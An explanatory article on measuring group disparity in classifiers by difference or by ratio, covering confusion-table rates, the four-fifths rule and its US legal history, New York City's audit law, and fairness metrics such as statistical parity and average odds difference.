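# Measuring group disparity in classifiers by difference or by ratio

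## What an audit of a classifier compares

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applications to approve, employers to decide which job applicants to interview, and courts to judge which defendants are likely to reoffend. Researchers and regulators want to know whether a classifier treats different groups alike, for example people of different races or sexes. In an audit for group disparity, the auditor calculates a rate for each group, such as the share of applicants who get an interview, and compares the rates.

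An auditor can compare two groups' rates by difference or by ratio. If 56% of one group and 40% of another get an interview, the second group's rate is 16 percentage points lower than the first's, or 71% of it. Software for auditing classifiers offers both measures. US employment practice uses the ratio, and its four-fifths rule flags ratios below 0.8. A classifier can look acceptable by one measure and poor by the other. The auditor chooses between them after deciding whom to count and which rate to compute.

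### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers use a model to turn the available facts about a person into a score, then apply a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or a no. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) explain why in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. If all mistakes are equally bad, the rule that makes the fewest estimates the probability that a person's true class is positive and answers yes when that probability exceeds one half. If wrongly accepting someone is much worse than wrongly rejecting them, the cut-off should be higher.

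*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of a commercial system that works this way. Applicants to 156 employers played online games built by the vendor pymetrics, which were meant to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. A model for each position turned an applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend". Of about 4.2 million applications, 41.8% were labelled "do not recommend". With about 2,400 applications per position, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those again, so the paper treats them as rejections. Some employers preferred to see three colours or five tiers instead of two labels, so the binary classifier is partly the analyst's simplification, but it is a reasonable one for studying who gets rejected.

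The favourable outcome is the decision that a person wants from the classifier, such as an interview, a loan or release from custody. Auditors also call it the positive outcome, so a false negative is a qualified person whom the classifier turns away. But Barocas and colleagues warn that people who build models to predict loan default usually label the default "positive", which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

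### What the auditor does

*Performing a Fairness Assessment*, part of the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for such audits, divides an audit into four steps: identify the possible harms, identify the groups who might suffer them, measure the harm to each group, and compare the results. In its hiring example, the harm is screening out a qualified candidate, measured as the share of each group's qualified candidates who are screened out. The first two steps require judgement about the setting, and the last two, though arithmetic, also involve choices.

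New York City has written some of those choices into law. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor finds the share of each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two that the tool moves forward, then divides each share by the highest share. In the rule's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward, so the women's ratio is 0.979.

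In an audit of two groups, the auditor examines how the classifier treats group B, the comparison group, relative to group A, the reference group.

### The table behind the rates

Suppose an employer's classifier screens 1,500 applicants for interview. Group A has 1,000 applicants, 600 of them qualified. The classifier selects 480 of the qualified applicants and 80 of the 400 unqualified ones. Group B has 500 applicants, 200 of them qualified. The classifier selects 140 of the qualified applicants and 60 of the 300 unqualified ones.

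| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, qualified** | 480 true positives | 120 false negatives | 600 |
| **Group A, not qualified** | 80 false positives | 320 true negatives | 400 |
| **Group A, all** | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |
| **Group B, qualified** | 140 true positives | 60 false negatives | 200 |
| **Group B, not qualified** | 60 false positives | 240 true negatives | 300 |
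| **Group B, all** | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Statisticians call such a cross-tabulation of decisions against true labels a confusion table. In the name of each cell, such as "false positive", the first word shows whether the decision was right and the second shows what the decision was. Each group needs its own table, because a single table for all 1,500 people would hide any difference between the groups.

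In a group of size n, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Four rates can be calculated from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 560/1,000 = 0.56 | 200/500 = 0.40 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 200/500 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 480/600 = 0.80 | 140/200 = 0.70 |
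| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 80/400 = 0.20 | 60/300 = 0.20 |

The selection rate is the share of the whole group that gets the favourable outcome. The base rate is the share whose true label is positive, here the share who are qualified, and would be the same under any classifier. Both rates happen to equal 0.40 in group B, where 200 people are selected and 200 are qualified, but only 140 people are both. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the classifier selects. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, which gives 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the classifier selects.

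A single equation ties the four together:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The selection rate is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56 for group A and 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.40 for group B. Two groups can therefore differ in selection rate because the classifier's error rates differ between them, because their base rates differ, or, as here, for both reasons.

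Another rate in the table is the share of selected people who are qualified, which is 480 of 560 in group A, or 0.86, and 140 of 200 in group B, or 0.70. Barocas and colleagues sort the dozens of proposed fairness criteria into three families by what they require to be equal across groups: acceptance rates, error rates, or how often people with the same score are truly positive. Statistical parity difference and equal opportunity difference, the measures at issue here, come from the first two families.

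### What data the rates need

Calculating selection rates requires two facts about each person, the group and the decision. True and false positive rates also require the true label. New York's rule uses only selection rates, so it requires no record of who was qualified. Bommasani and colleagues also found without such a record that pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants over the whole dataset, a difference of −5.8 percentage points and a ratio of 0.90.

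Even group membership is often missing. Only 40.2% of the pymetrics applicants reported their race, and employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. New York's worked example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The rule requires the auditor to state that number in the audit and the employer to publish it. Regulators have sometimes estimated group membership when they could not observe it. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) recounts how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used imputation, the statistical guessing of missing values, to detect racial disparities in auto lending in 2013. One well-known method uses Census data to infer race from names and locations. Leaving people out is no safer than guessing, since those who decline to state their race may fare differently from those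 who state it.

True labels are even harder to obtain. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it lends the money, and an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an auditor who uses only the people the classifier accepted will always find a gap of zero between the groups' true positive rates, whatever the real gap is. In the hiring example, the employer sees only the qualified people whom the classifier selected, 480 in group A and 140 in group B, so both rates come out as 1. The calculation leaves out the 120 qualified people in group A and the 60 in group B whom the classifier rejected.

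An auditor can instead predict the missing labels, but prediction errors then distort the measured gap. Suppose a model estimates that 90 of the 300 rejected applicants in group B were qualified, when the real number is 60, and gets group A exactly right. Group B's estimated true positive rate is then 140/230, or 0.61, and the measured gap to group A is −0.19 instead of −0.10. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion in a group depends on the product of its rejection rate and the model's average error on the people rejected. The same average error therefore causes more distortion in a group that the classifier rejects more often.

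Fairlearn advises auditors to ask whether a label such as "qualified" measures what they think it measures before they compute anything with it. In the pymetrics models, for example, the positive training examples were the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics's database. This label records who already holds the job, so an auditor who took it to mean "could do the job well" would misinterpret the true positive rate.

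### Which rate, and how to compare it

An auditor chooses which rate to compute within each group, then how to turn the groups' rates into one measure of disparity. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) call the rate the "base metric" and the formula that combines the groups' rates the "meta-metric". Their meta-metrics include the largest rate minus the smallest and the largest divided by the smallest.

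*Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) splits a measure of bias into four parts: the groups to compare, the rate to compute for each group, the operation that compares two rates, and the step that reduces many comparisons to one number. Any option for one part can go with any option for the others. The paper's catalogue of existing measures includes one that subtracts selection rates and another that divides them.

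The first and last parts are settled when there are two groups and a fixed reference group, but not when there are three groups. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online textbook chapter, uses a synthetic hiring dataset in which the classifier selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The chapter compares the highest rate with the lowest, giving a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.48, so neither figure includes the women's rate.

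Two audits of the same decisions can also correctly report different numbers because conventions for direction and baseline vary. Subtracting group A's rate from group B's gives a negative number when group B's rate is lower, whereas Fairlearn reports the absolute difference and arranges its ratios to be at most 1. The max-min ratio in Lum and colleagues' list divides the larger rate by the smaller, so selection rates of 0.56 and 0.40 would give 1.40 instead of 0.71. Fairlearn can also compare each group with everyone combined. The classifier in the hiring example selects 760 of 1,500 people, or 0.51, and compared with that rate, group B's difference shrinks to −0.11 and its ratio rises to 0.79.

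Taking group B against group A, the two rates and the two operations give four results:

| Rate compared | Group A | Group B | B minus A | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.56 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.875 |

The false positive rates are equal, so they give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

New York's rule uses a different rate for hiring tools that score candidates without selecting any, but the auditor still divides one rate by another. The auditor computes a "scoring rate" for each category, which is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. In the rule's example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82.

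Auditors tend to use some combinations of rate and operation more than others. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports three measures for its group analysis: the ratio of selection rates, the difference in selection rates, and the difference in true positive rates. There is no mathematical reason to omit the ratio of true positive rates, and omitting it makes it easy to confuse the choice of rate with the choice of operation. Someone who compares the selection ratio of 0.71 with the true positive difference of −0.10 has changed both, and cannot tell which change accounts for any disagreement. To see how dividing differs from subtracting, an auditor has to hold the rate fixed and compare 0.71 with −0.16 for selection rates, or 0.875 with −0.10 for true positive rates.

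## The four-fifths rule and the use of ratios in law

The impact ratio, which is group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is popular because of US employment law. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 with a threshold of 0.8, and computer scientists later borrowed both. In 2026 the agencies began to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule.

### The 1978 guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court held that such requirements can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.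 Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, or adverse impact, and call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

Raghavan and Kim write in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies that enforced the law had different guidelines on employment tests. To settle on one position, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in August 1978. Much of the document concerns validation, which means gathering evidence that a test measures or predicts job performance. An employer has to validate a test only if it has an adverse impact, so the agencies needed a practical way to decide which tests did.

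Their rule of thumb, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), compares each race, sex or ethnic group with the group that has the highest selection rate. The agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not if the rate is above four-fifths. In the hiring example, group B's rate of 0.40 is 0.71 times group A's rate of 0.56, so the rule flags the classifier. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer would have had to select 224 of group B's 500 applicants instead of 200.

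The Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small or if special recruitment has changed who applied. The regulators wrote of "differences", although they measure a ratio.

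The exceptions for recruitment and discouragement exist because the ratio depends on who applies. Suppose the employer advertises more widely and attracts 100 more applicants from group B, of whom the classifier selects 20. Group B's selection rate falls to 220/600, or 0.37, and the impact ratio falls from 0.71 to 0.65, although 20 more people from group B get interviews. If the employer instead discourages applications from 100 people in group B whom the classifier would have rejected, the rate rises to 200/400 and the ratio to 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule.

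A classifier is often only one step in hiring. The agencies usually look at the result of the whole process first, and examine the separate steps if the whole has an adverse impact. Courts are stricter: in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is not a defense for a test that disproportionately screens out one group. An employer who uses a classifier to choose interviewees therefore has reason to check the impact ratio for the classifier as well as for final hires.

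### Courts and statistical significance

A disparate-impact claim has three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. An impact ratio is evidence only for this step. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

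Judges treat the four-fifths rule as a benchmark at that step. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams in the New Haven fire department. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The Supreme Court noted that the results fell well below the 80% standard and accepted that the city faced a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require a defence. But in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), justices wrote that the rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court wrote that the rule "has not been particularly persuasive" as a requirement for a prima facie case.

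Courts rely more on tests of statistical significance than on the four-fifths rule. Such a test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the practice affected both groups alike. If that frequency is below a conventional cut-off, often 5%, the gap is statistically significant. Another convention comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case in which the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect. A standard deviation here is the typical size of a gap produced by chance.

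Raghavan and Kim use two imaginary firms to show why the ratio is not enough. Both firms hire 30% of male and 20% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67, but the first has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has 10. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still have been 0.67, but with men as the disadvantaged group. Raghavan and Kim regard the first firm's gap as clearly more meaningful. But even that gap is not significant at the 5% level, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same hiring rates, that probability would be less than one in a million.

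The opposite conflict arose in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested officers' and cadets' hair for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests on Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with just under 0.3% of those on white officers and cadets. Nearly everyone passed, so the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, far above four-fifths. The First Circuit Court of Appeals still held that the officers had established a prima facie case, because the gap was statistically significant.

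| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Impact ratio | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring example | 56% | 40% | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Firm with 100 men and 100 women | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| Boston drug test | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.99 | No | Yes |

The two methods give the same result for the hiring example, where the gap is almost six standard deviations. Their results differ in the other two cases because the impact ratio measures only the size of a disparity, while significance also depends on the number of applicants. A serious disparity may therefore not be significant in a small sample, and a trivial one can be significant in a very large sample. Raghavan and Kim report that courts consider both size and significance and apply no fixed formula.

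### What the rule catches and misses

Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Kim, a law professor, object to the four-fifths rule partly because developers mistake it for the law. The court cases show that an impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Even a proven disparate impact is legal if the employer can justify the practice and nobody can point to a better alternative. In 1978 the agencies presented the rule as a way to direct their attention to serious discrepancies and said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints.

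Raghavan and Kim also object that the rule is a poor measure, because it flags some practices that deserve no further scrutiny and passes others that do. Two reasons are sample size and selectivity, the share of applicants an employer accepts. They compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, although its rates differ by only half a percentage point. The second passes with a ratio of 0.81, although its rates differ by 17 points. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity, since its procedure affects far fewer Black applicants, but they add that judging this would require knowing more about the jobs and the procedures.

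The rule also works badly for classifiers that produce scores. The impact ratio depends on the cut-off, so an employer can look for a cut-off at which the groups' selection rates are close, even if the ranking strongly favours one group. If a manager then interviews people in order of score and stops after making an offer, the ranking determines who gets the job, regardless of the impact ratio at the cut-off.

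The impact ratio does not measure whether the classifier's decisions are correct. The employer in the hiring example could raise the ratio to 0.8 by selecting 24 more people from group B, whether all 24 were qualified or none were.

Of these criticisms, only the selectivity example depends on dividing selection rates instead of subtracting them. The difference in selection rates also ignores who is qualified, and moving a cut-off changes it just as easily. Selectivity affects significance tests too. Raghavan and Kim point out that a test based on the difference needs less data to detect a given gap when selection rates are close to 0 or 1 than when they are near one half.

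### How computer scientists adopted the rule

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015) brought the rule into machine learning in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the rate of favourable outcomes in the protected group, divided by the rate in the other group, is 0.8 or less. They argued that a classifier that does not use group membership can have a disparate impact only if the other data about people reveal their group to some extent. An analyst can therefore look for the risk by trying to predict group membership from that data, and can reduce it by altering the data to make the prediction harder.

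Later researchers and toolkits kept the name. In AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source library, the function that divides the two selection rates is called "disparate impact". The legal term covers much more, including the employer's justification and the search for alternatives, and the formula omits the Guidelines' exceptions for small samples and unusual applicant pools. Researchers also apply the 0.8 threshold far outside employment, as a general requirement for a fair model.

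The rule's purpose also changed. A court uses it to assess how a practice affected real applicants, while a developer who builds it into training searches for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. According to Raghavan and Kim, hiring vendors often do something similar by hand. They compare the groups' selection rates, remove the data that contributes to any significant gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it also protects the vendor's customers from lawsuits, because a plaintiff who finds no disparity in selection rates has trouble getting past the first step of a claim. Raghavan and Kim worry that developers who work this way learn little about why the disparity arose.

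Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) also applied the four-fifths rule in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit of the hiring vendor pymetrics.

### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected, pointing to the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain biases (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*).

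On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office reasons that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It argues that almost every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group, and that an employer cannot find out which group without analysing its results by race and sex. It also considers validation a heavy burden, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study. In its view, disparate impact is legitimate only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and statistics remain usable as evidence of intent.

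Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. A rule that requires proof of intent is hard to apply to such a tool. For Burrows, the important question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which validation is meant to establish. The dispute is therefore about what should follow from a low impact ratio, not whether to use a ratio or a difference.

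Agencies acted on the opinion and the President's orders within months. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department deleted its own copy of the Guidelines, which had applied to federal contractors, effective October 26. The deletion does not affect other agencies' use of them, according to the department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026). Outside employment, the Justice Department had already removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, and the Education Department rescinded its rule for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact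 rule* (2026).

The EEOC's copy is the most important one for private employers. The commission planned to rescind it as one of ten regulatory actions for the coming year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (July 2026). It sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but had announced no final vote by early December.

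Congress wrote the three-step disparate-impact claim into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it, so the claim would survive rescission of the Guidelines. Crowell & Moring note that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still face liability, though they will probably use the opinion's arguments in their defence. The EEOC could never make the four-fifths threshold binding, because Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan. A plaintiff who sues after rescission will still need statistical evidence of a disparity, and courts already prefer significance tests for that.

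### State, city and lending rules

The federal changes leave state discrimination laws in place. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, in a discrimination case a court can consider whether, and how well, an employer tested an automated system for bias. Some states also require employers to collect the race and sex data needed for such tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

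New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits to report impact ratios, measured against the highest group's rate as in the Guidelines, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.71 would have to publish the figure, but this law would not bar it from using the tool. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids erratic ratios for small groups. The published summary must then justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

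None of these rules requires the plain difference between two selection rates. The significance tests used in court come closest, since some, such as the z-test, divide that difference by its standard deviation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, prescribes no formula, but analysts who test credit models often report a standardized mean difference. They subtract group A's average score from group B's and divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores. If group A averages 650, group B averages 620 and the standard deviation is 100, the standardized mean difference is −0.30. This measure compares scores instead of decisions, so it does not depend on a cut-off.

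| Rule or practice | What the auditor computes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's | 0.8, with exceptions |
| Title VII lawsuits | The probability that chance alone would produce the gap in selection rates | Often 5%, weighed together with the size of the gap |
| Local Law 144 | Each group's selection rate or scoring rate divided by the highest group's | None, but the employer must publish the result |
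| Credit model testing | The difference in average scores divided by their standard deviation | None in the Act |

None of these calculations uses true labels.

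## Statistical parity difference, equal opportunity difference and their variants

US employment law compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates, but Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls the difference between those rates the most popular measure in early work on discrimination by classifiers. Researchers and software developers have since used differences in error rates too.

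### Five measures

In the formulas below, SR, TPR and FPR stand for the selection rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | SR of B − SR of A | −1 to 1 | 0.40 − 0.56 = −0.16 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR of B − TPR of A | −1 to 1 | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 |
| False positive rate difference | FPR of B − FPR of A | −1 to 1 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
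| Average odds difference | Mean of the TPR and FPR differences | −1 to 1 | (−0.10 + 0)/2 = −0.05 |
| Equalized odds difference | Larger of the TPR and FPR differences, ignoring signs | 0 to 1 | 0.10 |

Statistical parity difference is the rate at which the classifier selects people from group B minus the rate for group A. The value of −0.16 means that group B gets 16 fewer interviews per 100 applicants than group A. Equal opportunity difference is the same comparison among qualified applicants, where group B gets 10 fewer interviews per 100. False positive rate difference is the comparison among unqualified applicants, and it is zero here because the classifier selects 20 in every 100 from each group.

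The other two measures combine the gap among qualified applicants with the gap among unqualified ones. The average odds difference gives the two gaps equal weight, regardless of how many qualified and unqualified people applied, and shows whether the classifier favors one group on balance. The equalized odds difference is the size of the larger gap, without a sign, so it does not show which group is at a disadvantage. Neither measure uses odds in the statistical sense, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen.

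### From discrimination scores to equal opportunity

Calders and Verwer introduced their discrimination score in 2010, as part of a method for training classifiers not to discriminate. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) defines the score as the unprotected group's probability of a favourable outcome minus the protected group's. The hiring example therefore scores +0.16. The method fits a separate model to each group, then changes the counts of favourable and unfavourable outcomes in those models in small steps until the score is close to zero. If the classifier selects fewer people than there are positives in the training data, the method raises the protected group's count of favourable outcomes. Otherwise, it lowers the unprotected group's count.

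Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini developed similar measures to look for discrimination in records of past decisions. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), they computed the measures from a table of groups and decisions and tested them for statistical significance. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (2012), they subtract one group's denial rate from the other's and call the result the risk difference. The denial rates in the hiring example are 0.60 and 0.44, so the risk difference is +0.16. This is the same size as the difference in selection rates, because a denial rate is one minus a selection rate. They link the risk difference to British law, whereas Žliobaitė writes that Britain's Sex Discrimination Act used the ratio.

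Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave a statistical reason for using the difference. Common tests of whether two groups have different hiring rates start from the difference between the rates, so Kamiran and Calders considered it a reasonable measure of how severe the discrimination is. They added that similar arguments exist for a ratio. In their example, four of five men and two of five women get a job, and they describe women as 40% less likely to be accepted "in absolute numbers". The qualification is necessary because the gap is 40 percentage points, while in relative terms women are 50% less likely to be accepted.

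Kamiran and Calders also convert a difference into a number of decisions. They multiply the difference by both group sizes and divide by the combined size of the groups, which gives the number of selections to move from one group to the other to equalize the rates without changing the total. For the hiring example this is 0.16 × 1,000 × 500 / 1,500, or 53.3. Moving 53 interviews from group A to group B would bring the selection rates to 0.507 and 0.506. Kamiran and Calders used the formula to decide how many labels to change in a discriminatory training set.

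Later researchers adjusted the difference for circumstances that limit or explain it. The employer in the hiring example has only 760 interviews to give. If all of them went to group A, its selection rate would be 0.76 and group B's would be zero, so the statistical parity difference cannot go below −0.76. The normalized difference divides the actual gap by this limit:

largest gap = the smaller of (overall selection rate / A's share of applicants) and (overall rejection rate / B's share of applicants)

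The two candidate values are 0.507/0.667 = 0.76 and 0.493/0.333 = 1.48. The normalized difference is −0.16/0.76 = −0.21, so the gap is 21% of the largest possible with 760 interviews.

The unexplained difference, which Žliobaitė also describes, removes the part of the gap that comes from a legitimate characteristic, such as education. If the characteristic is being qualified, the calculation first averages the two groups' selection rates at each level, which gives 0.75 for qualified applicants and 0.20 for unqualified ones. If both groups had those rates, group A's overall selection rate would be 0.53 and group B's 0.42, because more of group A is qualified. That explains 0.11 of the 0.16 gap and leaves 0.05 unexplained. The average odds difference has the same size here only because the base rates, 0.60 and 0.40, average one half.

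Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criteria behind the error-rate measures in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They rejected equal selection rates as a criterion, partly because an employer could meet it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. Their equalized odds criterion requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group.

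Both criteria are equalities, so a classifier either meets them or does not. Hardt and colleagues plot each group as a point, with false positive rate on the horizontal axis and true positive rate on the vertical axis. In the hiring example, group A is at (0.20, 0.80) and group B is at (0.20, 0.70). Equalized odds requires the points to coincide, and equal opportunity requires them to be at the same height. Equal opportunity difference is the vertical distance between them, and equalized odds difference is the larger of the vertical and horizontal distances.

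The criteria give no reason to prefer a difference to a ratio. If two true positive rates are equal, their difference is 0 and their ratio is 1, so the choice matters only when the rates are unequal. Hardt and colleagues did not need to choose, because their method adjusts a classifier until the rates match. Software developers had to choose because an audit tool must report how far a classifier is from equality.

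### Averages that cancel

Suppose a classifier's true positive rate is 0.6 for group A and 0.8 for group B, and its false positive rate is 0.4 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Its error rate is twice as high for group A, among both qualified and unqualified people. Subtracting group A's rates from group B's gives gaps of +0.2 and −0.2, so the average odds difference is 0.

The documentation of AIF360, IBM's AI Fairness 360 library, nevertheless states that an average odds difference of 0 "indicates equality of odds". The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* likewise describes 0 as perfect fairness under the equalized odds criterion. Both statements are wrong when nonzero gaps in the true and false positive rates cancel out. An average of 0 is necessary for equalized odds but not sufficient.

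Fairlearn's developers noticed the problem in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support "average odds"*, where they discussed whether to add an average to their library. One was surprised that AIF360 would let the gaps cancel, since the two error rates are separated to show what overall accuracy conceals. Another proposed reporting the larger gap by default, with an option to average the absolute gaps. A third would generally advise people to report the two rates separately, which makes any trade-off between them explicit.

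AIF360 has a second function, average odds error, that averages the absolute values of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, and IBM offers a similar measure in its commercial software. Taking absolute values prevents opposite differences from cancelling, but the average can still understate a large gap in one rate. If the true positive rates differ by 0.3 and the false positive rates are equal, the average is 0.15.

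Reversing one sign in the average odds formula changes which disparities it misses. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the guide to a library from the financial company, reverses the true positive gap, so its version averages A minus B for true positive rates and B minus A for false positive rates. The result equals group A's balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) minus group B's, so it measures whether the classifier is more accurate for one group. It is 0, and so misses the disparity, when a classifier is stricter with group B by the same amount for qualified and unqualified members. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* describes the measure as a difference in false positive and false negative rates. Taken literally, that is Fidelity's version, because a higher false negative rate means a lower true positive rate.

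The table below compares the versions on four cases. The last case uses numbers from *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, part of Amazon Web Services' guide to its auditing tool SageMaker Clarify. In that case, the classifier correctly identifies 65 of 70 truly positive people in the favoured group and 20 of 27 in the other.

| Case | TPR gap | FPR gap | AIF360's average | Fidelity's average | Average without signs | Equalized odds difference |
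|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring example | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| More accurate for B | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stricter with B | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AWS example | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

An auditor who sees only Fidelity's figure of 0.04 for the AWS example could easily miss a gap of 19 percentage points among people who deserved the favourable outcome.

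### Swapping the groups or the outcomes

If the auditor makes group B the reference group, the statistical parity difference in the hiring example changes from −0.16 to +0.16. The other signed differences also change sign, but the equalized odds difference stays the same. An auditor who flags only values below −0.1 would then pass the classifier, although its decisions have not changed.

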